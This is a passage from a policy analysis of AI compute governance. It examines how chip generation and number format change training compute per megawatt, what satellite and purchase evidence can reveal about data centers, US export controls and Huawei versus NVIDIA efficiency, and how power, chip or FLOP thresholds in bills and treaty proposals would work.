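The lower-precision format contributes more than the newer hardware to peak rates in every row, but less to delivered training, even in the high case. A forecast that multiplies datasheet ratios will therefore overstate how much of the gain comes from lower precision.

The hardware gain includes savings across the whole site as well as improvements in the chips. For Rubin, the chip accounts for a factor of 2.2. The other factor of 1.5 comes from using less power for servers, cooling and power conversion for each watt that reaches a chip.

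The split also depends on the format used to compare the hardware. Replacing H100s with Rubins multiplies the site's peak by 1.8 in BF16 but by 3.9 in FP8. NVIDIA put most of Rubin's new arithmetic circuits into the shorter formats, so that improvement appears in the table as a gain from precision, although a site can get it only by buying new chips.

### The power needed for a given run

The same figures show how much power a site needs to complete a training run of a given size in 90 days. The smaller run in the table below is at the EU AI Act's threshold for systemic risk.

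| Chip and format | Power for 10^25 FLOP (MW) | Power for 10^26 FLOP (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| A100, BF16 | 9.2 | 92 |
| H100, BF16 | 5.1 | 51 |
| H100, FP8 | 3.2–3.9 | 32–39 |
| B300, FP8 | 2.0–2.4 | 20–24 |
| B300, FP4 | 1.4–2.0 | 14–20 |
| Rubin, FP4 | 1.0–1.9 | 10–19 |

A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 10,000 A100s or 290 to 550 Rubins. The Rubins fit in four to eight racks. The required power is inversely proportional to the length of the run, so a 180-day run needs half as much as a 90-day run. Very small sites may need slightly more power than the table shows, because its figures are based on the same cooling and conversion losses at every size.

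### What an observer can see when the chips change

Google's Omaha site shows how little the building itself reveals. Epoch AI estimates that each of its three finished buildings has 79 MW of power for computing, and expects two more of the same size. Its estimates of their compute, in H100-equivalents, are very different:

| Building | Start of operation | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 40,000 |
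| 2 | November 2024 | 48,000 |
| 3 | June 2026 | 111,000 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projected) | 304,000 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projected) | 401,000 |

The tenfold range comes from the chips that Epoch AI assumes Google will install. If Google later refitted the first building with the chips projected for the fifth, the building's compute would rise tenfold at the same power. Sites with the same compute can also need very different amounts of power. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Chester VA* puts that site at 88,000 H100-equivalents on 82 MW, while Omaha's first two buildings together have the same compute on 158 MW.

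Satellite images show construction better than later changes inside a building. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that a finished data center undergoes few large external changes, and that vehicles may be the only sign of activity. Images taken before the roof goes on could show how many rows of racks a building will have, but the roof would hide a later refit.

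A refit may not need new cooling equipment either. Rubin systems use the same rack as the B200 generation and accept water at 45°C, according to Lockwood, and NVIDIA advertises "a seamless transition from prior generations". The most obvious change would be inside the building, where the number of racks would fall by more than a third while electricity use barely changed. Each Rubin rack needs about 250 kW, including its share of site cooling, so 100 MW supports about 400 of them, compared with about 630 GB200 racks.

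Replacing air-cooled servers should leave more evidence. NVIDIA specifies intake air at 10–30°C for its B300 server, so a site in a hot climate would often have to chill the air. An owner who switched to warm-water cooling might shut down the chillers and install simple radiators outside. An analyst who saw new radiators but no new substation would have good reason to suspect a refit, but couldn't tell from the radiators which chips were inside.

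Some evidence shows only whether a site is running. Epoch AI concluded that a building in Chester was operating because a satellite image showed colored streaks, which moving fans cause. SatVu (2025) published a thermal satellite image showing heat from the cooling systems and substations of a bitcoin-mining data center in Texas. Neither method can distinguish an old chip from a new one that gives off the same heat.

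Purchases and deliveries are harder to hide. Epoch AI estimates that servers and networking cost $26 billion per gigawatt of computing power, and finds that chip cost per watt has stayed nearly flat over time. Refitting the 100 MW site would therefore cost about $2.4 billion. A full set of B300 servers would arrive in about 5,700 packages of 208 kg each, nearly 1,200 tonnes in total.

Purchase records usually identify the buyer but not the building. Epoch AI's method of inferring the chips from the owner and the opening date is reasonable for a first installation, but it would miss a refit three years later. To detect one, an analyst would have to match the owner's later purchases to its other new buildings and see which chips were left over.

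If the 100 MW site might use any chip and format in the first table, its training compute could be anywhere from 1.1 × 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, a ninefold range. The next table shows how much each kind of evidence narrows that range, still assuming 40% utilization in BF16.

| Evidence | What it establishes | Remaining range from chip and format |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling units in satellite images | Power, usually within a factor of 1.4 | 9× |
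| Electricity meter | Power, almost exactly | 9× |
| Thermal images or moving fans | Whether the site is running | 9× |
| Purchases traced to the site | Chip generation | None for the A100, 1.6× for the H100, 2.2× for the B300, 2.8× for Rubin |
| Rack count combined with a meter | Power per rack, which suggests the generation | Same as for purchases, if the match is right |
| Reliable records from the chips | Chip generation and format | At most 1.9× |

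Knowing which chips are installed narrows the estimate far more than measuring the power better. Cooling equipment can be a weaker guide to power than the table suggests. At xAI's Colossus, the estimate based on cooling equipment ranged from 200 to 500 MW, while the site's published capacity was 300 MW.

Records from the chips would help most, but they require the owner's cooperation and secure hardware. Baker and colleagues describe built-in security features that could make chips log their own activity, but warn that these features still have unsolved technical problems. Baker and colleagues see satellite images as a supplement to such methods. Whistleblowers and staff interviews may be more practical in the near term, since the people who installed the new racks know what is in them.

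### How small a site can be before observers miss it

New chips also let a developer do a large training run at a site that is hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten studied how enforcing an international AI agreement would change as the compute needed to break it shrank. They sorted the measures in eight proposals into three tasks: controlling what monitored chips do, bringing newly made chips under monitoring, and finding existing undeclared chips.

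They expect the first two tasks to remain feasible as facilities get smaller. Inspectors can monitor chips individually, and very few companies can make new ones. TSMC manufactures almost all advanced processors, three firms produce high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Finding undeclared chips is the task most likely to fail, because small data centers look like ordinary buildings.

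Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect sites above about 10 MW. Their evidence is Joshua Clymer's Data Center Classifier, published in 2025, which found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the classifier's true limit could be well below 10 MW.

The physical explanation is more convincing than four missed sites. Large data centers have unusual cooling equipment, and smaller ones don't:

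| Power | Typical cooling equipment | Why it does or doesn't stand out |
|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | The building needs only about 2,000 m², and just 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 m² have a cooling tower |
| 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have them too |
| 0.1 MW | Small outdoor condensers beside a 12-meter container | 43% of US commercial buildings have similar air conditioning |

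Cooling towers are the most distinctive feature, but they make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW, which is around where Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit. Some much larger sites are also hard to recognize. Epoch AI notes that standard Amazon data centers have no obvious fans outside but can house tens of thousands of Amazon's own AI chips.

Electricity records have a similar problem. A utility will notice a customer that draws 10 MW day and night, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines do that too. Pilz and Heim, whom Koopmanschap and Barten cite, earlier estimated that there were 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Millions of other businesses in the United States alone have a load comparable to the 0.1 MW threshold. Using both methods helps, because a building that looks normal from above may still use a suspicious amount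 of electricity.

These limits assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. An owner could generate its own power to stay out of the utility's records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, enough for about 100,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding a site of that size would be difficult but can't be ruled out.

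Koopmanschap and Barten also use chip sales to set a rough upper limit on hidden compute. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for. If an agreement also tracked every new chip, inspectors would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

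### The compute below 10 MW keeps growing

Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 MW with 10,000 H100-equivalents, but of the two, a satellite can detect only the power. A site's cooling equipment depends on how much heat it releases, not on how many operations it performs. As chips become more efficient, more compute fits within the same power limit.

In 90 days, a 10 MW site could do 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP of training with A100s in BF16, or 2.0 × 10^25 with H100s. With Rubins in FP4, it could do between 5.2 × 10^25 and 10^26. Even a 3.2 MW site, the size of the largest one that Clymer's classifier missed, could do 1.7 to 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP with Rubins, which is over the EU's threshold.

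Koopmanschap and Barten recognize that better hardware fits the same compute into smaller facilities, but they label their detection limits in H100-equivalents at a constant 1 kW each, so the labels will become more misleading with each chip generation. The compute that fits below 10 MW would double in about two and a half years if compute per watt grew 34% a year, the rate Pilz and colleagues measured. It would double in a year and a half at the 60% a year that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites.

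Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the 10 MW figure rests on a single analysis of public data, which shows that sites of that size can be detected but not that smaller ones can't. Intelligence agencies may already be able to find smaller sites. But even if they could detect sites down to 5 MW, a developer that moved from H100s in BF16 to B300s in FP8 could do at least as much training below 5 MW as it previously could below 10 MW.

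## Why the same megawatt yields different compute in different countries

Some countries cannot buy the most power-efficient AI chips. The United States restricts their export to China, and Chinese chips do less work per joule. If two countries each had a 1 GW limit, one using NVIDIA's Rubin chips could do roughly three to eight times as much training as one using Huawei's Ascend 910C.

### The US limits and the chips NVIDIA made to fit them

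The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, first restricted sales of AI chips to China in October 2022. Exporters needed a license for any chip with a TPP (operation rate times bit length) of 4,800 or more that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 GB/s or more. NVIDIA's A100 met both conditions. For China, NVIDIA made a version called the A800, which had the same arithmetic speed but slower links, at 400 GB/s. It later made the same change to the H100 to produce the H800.

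In October 2023 the Bureau dropped the condition about links, so both chips now needed a license. It also added limits on performance density (TPP per square millimeter):

| TPP | Performance density at which controls apply |
|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 or more |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 or more |
| Below 1,600 | None |

NVIDIA responded with the H20, a version of the H100 with about 85% less 16-bit speed. Its TPP is 2,368 and its density about 2.9, just under two of these limits. The US government nevertheless required licenses for it from April 2025, then began granting them that summer.

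| Chip | 16-bit peak (trillion FLOP/s) | Rated power (W) | Peak FLOP per joule | Link speed (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 400 | 0.78 × 10^12 | 600 |
| A800 | 312 | 400 | 0.78 × 10^12 | 400 |
| H100 | 989 | 700 | 1.4 × 10^12 | 900 |
| H800 | 989 | 700 | 1.4 × 10^12 | 400 |
| H20 | 148 | 400 | 0.37 × 10^12 | 900 |
| H200 | 989 | 700 | 1.4 × 10^12 | 900 |

The A800 and H800 have slower links between chips than the A100 and H100, but the same peak FLOP per joule. Slower links can leave chips idle during training, though careful software can hide much of the delay. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s and still got useful work equal to 34% of their 16-bit peak.

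The H20 lost arithmetic speed instead, and its peak efficiency is lower than that of the V100 from 2017. Its power didn't fall in proportion because its memory is slightly faster than the H100's. At 5 pJ per bit, moving 4 trillion bytes per second takes 160 W, or two-fifths of the chip's rated power.

The H20's fast memory makes its remaining arithmetic units easier to keep busy. *SGEMM-cube* (2025), a paper on matrix multiplication, calculates that an H100 must do about 295 operations per byte fetched to keep its arithmetic units from waiting for data, while the H20 needs only 37. The H20 should therefore reach a higher utilization than the H100, but not nearly enough to make up for a fourfold difference in peak FLOP per joule.

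### The H200, which both governments have held up

The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. President Trump said in December 2025 that NVIDIA could sell it to approved Chinese customers. The rule that followed, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), lets officials consider applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. The B200 has a TPP of 35,200, far over the TPP limit.

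Exporters also can't ship more than half as many units of a product to China and Macau as they sell for use in the United States, and an American laboratory has to test samples of each shipment. They have to state the chip's peak power at its maximum TPP, and the Bureau can use those two numbers to calculate peak operations per joule for every chip it licenses.

Few H200s seem to have reached Chinese data centers. In May 2026, Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026) reported that each approved company could buy up to 75,000 of them, but that NVIDIA had delivered none. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) later reported that NVIDIA sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H100's generation to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, though not all were necessarily H200s.

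On November 17, NVIDIA's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping H200s to China. She didn't explain why, but Beijing had been restricting imports to promote domestic chips. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* cites Reuters reports that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Chinese approval, while several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each.

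The US government has never approved sales of Blackwell chips to China. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, Trump suggested in November 2026 that it might do so in two or three years, once the chips are no longer the most advanced.

Chinese companies found another way to use restricted chips, which was to rent them in other countries. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as direct sales to China dried up. A rule issued in November 2026 now requires a license if a supplier knows that its chips will give companies based in China, or in certain other countries, access to a total TPP above 12 million. The limit applies to a single data center or to several linked ones. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026),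 the rule also covers chips that are already installed abroad if their use changes. (It formally repeals the country caps of 2025 as well.)

About 750 H100s have a combined TPP of 12 million, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). They would need about 1.2 MW. Reaching the same total with Rubins, which have a TPP of 140,000 each, would take 86 chips and 0.3 MW.

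### Huawei's chips

Huawei's Ascend line is the main Chinese alternative. The Ascend 910C went into large systems in 2025 and has a 16-bit peak of about 780 trillion FLOP/s, slightly less than an H100. The 910C combines two 910B processors, according to TechSpot's *Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 could outpace Nvidia in the AI race, study suggests*, so a 910B should have about half that peak.

The 910 series has no circuits for FP8 or FP4. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team from Huawei and SiliconFlow ran DeepSeek's R1 model in 8-bit integers instead. The results imply a peak of about 1,500 trillion integer operations per second for each 910C.8-bit integers work for inference, but the main 8-bit training recipes use FP8, so a developer who trains on these chips will probably use BF16.

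The 950 series adds both shorter formats. Its first product, the Atlas 350 card, uses the 950PR chip. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* (2026) gives the card's FP4 peak as 1,560 trillion FLOP/s and its rated power as 600 W, and describes the card as the first Chinese accelerator optimized for FP4. Huawei aims the 950PR at inference and a sister chip, the 950DT, at training. The 950DT has the same peak rates but much faster memory, which probably takes more power.

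| Chip | Rated power (W) | 16-bit FLOP per joule | 8-bit operations per joule | FP4 FLOP per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H20 | 400 | 0.37 × 10^12 | 0.74 × 10^12 | – |
| NVIDIA H200 | 700 | 1.4 × 10^12 | 2.8 × 10^12 | – |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 1,800 | 2.2 × 10^12 | 9.7 × 10^12 | 19 × 10^12 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | about 380* | about 1.0 × 10^12 | about 2.0 × 10^12† | – |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 760* | about 1.0 × 10^12 | about 2.0 × 10^12† | – |
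| Huawei Atlas 350 (950PR) | 600 | missing | 1.3 × 10^12‡ | 2.6 × 10^12 |

\* Inferred from the power of a complete Huawei system, assuming the chips use the same share of that power as in an H100 server
† Integer operations
‡ Assumes the FP8 rate is half the FP4 rate, as in Huawei's specifications for the 950PR chip

On these figures, the Atlas 350 does less than half as many FP8 operations per joule as an H200, and comes close to the H200's FP8 rate only in FP4. It also appears to be less efficient in 8 bits than the 910C, although the 910C's power draw is inferred and its 8-bit operations use integers, which take less energy than floating-point numbers.

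Cambricon, another Chinese supplier, designs the Siyuan chips, but reliable power ratings for its recent products are hard to find. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that Beijing considered requiring companies that import H200s to buy Ascend or Siyuan chips as well.

### CloudMatrix 384 and the GB200 NVL72

Huawei makes up for slower chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs into one system that fills 16 racks, four of which hold only network switches. NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 links 72 Blackwell GPUs in a single rack.

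The best-known comparison, SemiAnalysis's *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, April 2025), estimates that Huawei's system has 1.7 times the peak 16-bit throughput of NVIDIA's but draws 4.1 times the power. The table applies this power ratio to the 125–135 kW that Supermicro lists for a GB200 rack.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 384 | 72 |
| 16-bit peak (FLOP/s) | 3.0 × 10^17 | 1.8 × 10^17 |
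| 16-bit peak per accelerator (trillion FLOP/s) | 780 | 2,500 |
| Power (kW) | 510–550 | 125–135 |
| Power per accelerator (W) | 1,330–1,440 | 1,740–1,880 |
| 16-bit FLOP per joule | 0.54–0.59 × 10^12 | 1.3–1.4 × 10^12 |
| 8-bit operations per joule | 1.0–1.1 × 10^12 (integer) | 2.7–2.9 × 10^12 (FP8) |
| FP4 FLOP per joule | – | 5.3–5.8 × 10^12 |

NVIDIA's system therefore does about 2.5 times as many 16-bit operations per joule. The subtitle of the SemiAnalysis article gives the ratio as 2.6, while Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* gives 2.3, citing the same analysts. All of these ratios are based on an outside estimate of Huawei's power draw, not a measurement.

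The gap is wider when each system trains in its fastest practical format. At peak, a GB200 in FP4 does almost ten times as many operations per joule as a 910C in BF16. That is four times the gap when both use BF16, but most of the increase disappears in real training.

Zuo and colleagues' inference tests suggest that Huawei's chips can use their peak speed efficiently. When reading prompts, each 910C processed 4.45 tokens per second for every trillion operations per second of peak speed. The team reports that this is better than published results for the H100 and H800. But the figure measures useful work per unit of peak speed, not per joule, and the team tested its own software. Training also puts different demands on the network and memory than inference does.

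### Where the gap comes from

Most of the difference in 16-bit efficiency probably comes from manufacturing. The Ascend 910B and 910C use a 7 nm process, while TSMC makes Blackwell on a 4 nm-class process and Rubin on a 3 nm one. The A100 is also a 7 nm chip, and at 0.78 × 10^12 FLOP per joule it is no more efficient than the 910C. So Huawei's designers don't seem to waste more energy than NVIDIA's did with similar transistors.

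Patel and colleagues found that Huawei still depended on foreign suppliers for its 910 series chips. SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, has a 7 nm process, but TSMC had made the vast majority of the chips. Huawei got around the sanctions by buying about $500 million of wafers through another company, Sophgo. Every 910B and 910C that the US government, TechInsights and others obtained contained TSMC silicon.

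The system's design adds to its power use. Huawei has to link its chips across many racks, so it uses optics because it can't rely on copper cable as NVIDIA does within a rack. Each system needs 6,912 optical transceivers, or 18 per chip.

Low yield, meaning that many of the chips on each wafer are defective, raises the cost of each working chip and limits how many Huawei can sell, but it doesn't directly change the energy per operation. It may change how owners run the chips. An owner who is short of chips but not of electricity will run each one as fast as possible, which uses more energy per operation. If a treaty capped that owner's power use, the owner could recover some efficiency by slowing the chips down, provided there were enough of them.

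Memory also limits the supply. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei had stockpiled 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory, mostly from Samsung, before the United States banned its export to China. That was enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. They also described a workaround in which a supplier shipped memory attached to a cheap chip, so that buyers could legally import the package and then remove the memory.

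Huawei switched to its own memory for the 950 series. The 950PR's memory moves 1.6 trillion bytes per second. *StrataCL* (2026), a paper on communication software for Huawei's systems, gives the same figure for each half of the older 910C, so the 950PR has half the 910C's total memory bandwidth. The 950DT's memory moves 4 trillion bytes per second, which is still less than a fifth of Rubin's bandwidth.

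### Two states with a gigawatt each

Suppose a treaty limits two states to 1 GW of AI data centers each. State A can buy NVIDIA's newest chips, and State B can only buy Huawei's. Both states run their data centers at full load with a PUE of 1.10 or slightly more.

State A's figures are ten times those of the 100 MW site in the previous section. For State B, each 910C needs about 1,390 W within its system and 1,530 W including cooling and power conversion. The Atlas 350 needs about 1,340 W by the formula that Pilz and colleagues use. State B's software is less mature, so its 16-bit utilization is between 30% and 40%, compared with 40% for State A.

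| State and hardware | Chips | Peak FLOP/s in the format used | Delivered FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: Rubin, FP4 | 286,000 | 1.0 × 10^22 | 6.7–12.8 × 10^20 |
| A: B300, FP8 | 450,000 | 2.0 × 10^21 | 5.3–6.5 × 10^20 |
| B: Ascend 910C, BF16 | 650,000 | 5.1 × 10^20 | 1.5–2.0 × 10^20 |
| B: Atlas 350, FP8 | 750,000 | 5.8 × 10^20 | 1.1–1.9 × 10^20 |

**With Rubins against 910Cs, State A gets 3.3 to 8.4 times as much training compute, and about five times is a reasonable central estimate.** With B300s in FP8, the ratio is 2.6 to 4.2. A negotiator who compared peak rates from datasheets would put State A's advantage with Rubins at 20 times.

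The largest uncertainty, a factor of almost two, is how fast Rubin will train in practice. State B's utilization accounts for another factor of 1.3. With a 17% token overhead in FP4, State A's advantage would be a factor of 2.8 to 7.2.

The Atlas 350 row is weaker evidence than the 910C row because it uses an inference card as a stand-in for the 950DT and assumes that the chip's 16-bit rate is half its FP8 rate. If the row is roughly right, Huawei's newer generation gives State B no more training per megawatt than the old one.

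State B could still train very large models. In 90 days, its gigawatt of 910Cs could perform 1.2 to 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP, more than three times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 3.

Sales of H200s to State B would cut State A's advantage with Rubins from about five times to about two and a half, because a gigawatt of H200s delivers 3.3 to 4.1 × 10^20 FLOP/s in FP8, about twice as much as a gigawatt of 910Cs. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would need about 940 MW, nearly all of State B's allowance. H20s would not help State B under a power cap, because a gigawatt of them has only a third of the 16-bit peak of a gigawatt of 910Cs.

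### What each state would want from a treaty

An equal power cap favors State A and adds to the effect of its export controls. Without a cap, State B can make up for worse chips by using more of them and more electricity, but under a cap, every chip that State A refuses to sell lowers State B's total compute. State B would therefore have good reason to reject a cap unless it came with access to better chips or a larger allowance.

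If an equal compute cap instead allowed each state 5 × 10^20 delivered FLOP/s, State A would need 0.4 to 0.75 GW with Rubins and State B would need 2.5 to 3.3 GW with 910Cs. State A would then have to accept that State B's data centers draw several times as much power as its own, and trust that their chips are as inefficient as State B claims.

That trust would be hard to establish. Suppose the treaty gave State B 5 GW to make up for its 910Cs, and State B later filled those sites with B300s. It would then have two to five times as much FP8 compute as State A has on 1 GW of Rubins. Any allowance based on inefficient chips gives its holder a reason to understate how good its chips are and then secretly replace them with better ones. State A would want inspectors to check which chips State B is using, and State B might refuse on security grounds.

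Electricity is cheap enough that data centers can afford inefficient chips when nobody caps their power. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) modeled a 100 MW data center in the United States for the Carnegie Endowment. In their main scenario, electricity cost less than 5% of the site's annual revenue, and doubling its price reduced the site's lifetime value of about $10 billion by $441 million. Chips that need 2.5 times as much electricity for the same work would raise the electricity bill as much as a 2.5-fold price increase. If the cost rises in proportion, that would be about $660 million, or less than 7% of the site's value. The true penalty would be larger, because the owner would also need more buildings, cooling and chips.

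China can supply the power. Patel and colleagues note that since 2011 it has added as much capacity as the entire US grid, and they argue that its AI industry is short of silicon rather than electricity. Their estimates support this. A stockpile of memory for 1.6 million 910Cs would support about 2.4 GW of data centers and deliver 3.7 to 5.0 × 10^20 FLOP/s. Matching State A's gigawatt of Rubins would take 2 million to 5.5 million 910Cs. So if State B had only that stockpile, a power cap much above 2.4 GW wouldn't restrict it, but a 1 GW cap would idle more than half its chips.

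A cap on power used within a country would also miss chips its companies rent abroad. If State B's developers trained on Blackwell chips in Malaysia, the electricity would count toward Malaysia's total. The US rule of November 2026 counts computing power by the nationality of the company that uses it, but a power meter can't identify that company. Renting can also work in the other direction. TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) reports that Huawei planned to open the service in China on September 30 and to customers abroad on November 30.

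### Is the gap closing?

Published opinions differ partly because some writers compare whole systems and others compare chips. Patel and colleagues judged Huawei to be a generation behind in chips but a generation ahead in connecting them, and thought observers underestimated China's chip and memory manufacturers. TechSpot took this to mean that Huawei might soon outpace NVIDIA, a stronger claim than Patel and colleagues made in their comparison. Adding chips to a system can raise its total speed, but it doesn't increase the amount of computation per joule.

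Huawei now plans a new generation every year. In September 2026 it moved the Ascend 960DT, its next training chip, forward by three quarters to early 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap*. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* compares the planned chips with NVIDIA's and concludes that they will remain well behind through 2029:

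| Chip | Planned release | FP8 peak (trillion FLOP/s) | FP4 peak (trillion FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Ascend 960DT | Early 2027 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 3,600 | 14,000 |
| Ascend 980 | 2029 | 7,200 | 28,000 |
| NVIDIA Rubin, for comparison | Late 2026 | 17,500 | 35,000 |

The article somewhat understates how the 960DT compares with the H200. It gives the H200's FP8 rate as 4,000 trillion FLOP/s, which is about twice the dense rate and probably a sparse one. On dense rates, the 960DT would match the H200 but arrive a little over three years later. The conclusion about 2029 holds either way, since the Ascend 980 would still be slower than Rubin in both formats.

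Whether Huawei is catching up on speed depends on the starting point. From the 950DT to the 980, its FP8 rate would grow by 93% a year, faster than NVIDIA's 72% a year from the H100 to Rubin. But the 950DT is a low base, because the earlier 910C was already faster in 8-bit integers. Measured from the 910C in 2025, the growth would be 48% a year.

The gap in peak efficiency between Nvidia's and Huawei's chips, which matters to a state with a fixed power supply, has recently widened. Nvidia's B200 does about 2.2 times as many 8-bit operations per rated joule as Huawei's 910C. Nvidia's Rubin does about six to seven and a half times as many as Huawei's Atlas 350, depending on Rubin's power setting. The gap in number formats has narrowed, since developers can now train in FP8 or FP4 on a Chinese chip. Huawei's later chips might be more efficient than the Atlas 350, but its roadmap lists their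 speeds and not their power ratings.

Production may matter more than either. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said in September 2026 that the company couldn't make enough chips even for China. Huawei's largest planned 950DT system holds 8,192 chips, but the one it showed publicly that July had 1,024. Gerke reports in *Huawei Ascend 950DT* that DeepSeek is planning a gigawatt-scale cluster of these chips. If each chip needs as much power as an Atlas 350, a full gigawatt would require about 750,000 chips, or more than 90 of Huawei's largest planned systems.

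## Rules and treaty proposals that count megawatts, chips or operations

The gigawatt treaty in that example is invented. Lawmakers in the United States have written megawatt limits into domestic bills, but proposals for international agreements count operations or chips. None of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten surveyed sets a limit in watts.

### Megawatts in American bills

The US Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders, would halt the construction of AI data centers until Congress passes laws on AI safety, jobs and the environment. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a matching bill in the House in June 2026, according to Ocasio-Cortez's office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Under the Senate text, a site counts as an AI data center if it meets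 either of these tests:

- It develops or runs AI models "at scale", whatever its power.
- Its rated capacity or peak load is above 20 MW, and it has either racks that can draw 20 kW or more or cooling that brings liquid to individual components.

The 20 MW figure is therefore never sufficient by itself. The rack and cooling conditions separate AI hardware from ordinary servers, which usually draw much less power per rack. Two of NVIDIA's DGX H100 servers in one rack would just pass 20 kW, and a GB200 rack draws at least six times that. The bill doesn't say what "at scale" means, so the power test gives officials a clearer line for large sites.

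The bill also bans "upgrading" existing AI data centers. That could stop an owner from replacing old chips with new ones that do several times as much work on the same power. But the bill doesn't define upgrading, and officials might not notice new chips. The quarterly reports they would have to publish would cover each site's energy, water, noise and wages, but not its chips or computing capacity. The Secretary of Energy could send inspectors to find out more.

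New York's S.9144 uses a simpler test, based on power alone. DLA Piper's *New York proposes moratorium on data center permits* (2026) describes a proposed ban of at least three years on state and local permits for any data center capable of using 20 MW or more. The bill would leave existing permits in place, but an unfinished site couldn't get any further permits. Buckley, Devlin and Prisco (2026), in *NYS proposes sweeping data center moratorium and regulatory review (S9144)*, call the bill's moratorium one of the most expansive among US states.

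In June 2026 the New York legislature passed a narrower bill and sent it to Governor Kathy Hochul. According to Bloomberg Government's *New York Lawmakers Send Hochul One-Year Ban on New Data Centers* (2026), she hadn't supported a moratorium outright but was weighing the measure. The one-year pause would again apply to data centers of 20 MW or more. Greenberg Traurig's *New York Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium Bill, Awaits Governor's Approval* explains that it covers only permits from the state's environmental department and exempts projects already under construction and changes to existing permits. So an owner could probably refit an existing site with newer chips during the pause.

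The same bill would also create a separate electricity and water rate for data centers above 20 MW and set labor standards for building those above 5 MW, according to Broadband Breakfast's *New York Assembly Approves One Year Pause on Large Data Centers*. Lawmakers in at least a dozen other states have proposed moratoriums. Maine's legislature passed one, but the governor vetoed it.

New York's lawmakers were worried mainly about electricity bills, water and emissions. Megawatts are the right unit for strain on the grid, because 20 MW of Rubins draws as much power as 20 MW of A100s. The federal bill also cites the risk that AI could escape human control or wipe out humanity. Power is only a rough guide to that risk, and a 20 MW threshold becomes less strict as chips improve, because each megawatt then supports more training compute.

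### Operations and chips in international proposals

Four of the eight international proposals set numerical limits. The other four concentrate on verification and leave the numbers open. Koopmanschap and Barten list these thresholds:

| Proposal | Ban on training runs above | Licensing or monitoring of runs above | Ban on computing speeds above | Licensing or monitoring of speeds above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
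| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | – | 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | – | – | – |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^17 FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^18 FLOP/s |

The compute limits in the bans differ by a factor of 1,000. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 3 took 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is far above the two lower limits but about a third of the two higher ones.

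The table gives no number format for the speed limits, though the format greatly affects how much hardware they allow. At 16 bits, 10^19 FLOP/s is the peak rate of about 10,000 H100s, which need 16 MW. If the limit applied to FP4 rates, fewer than 300 Rubins using 1 MW would reach it.

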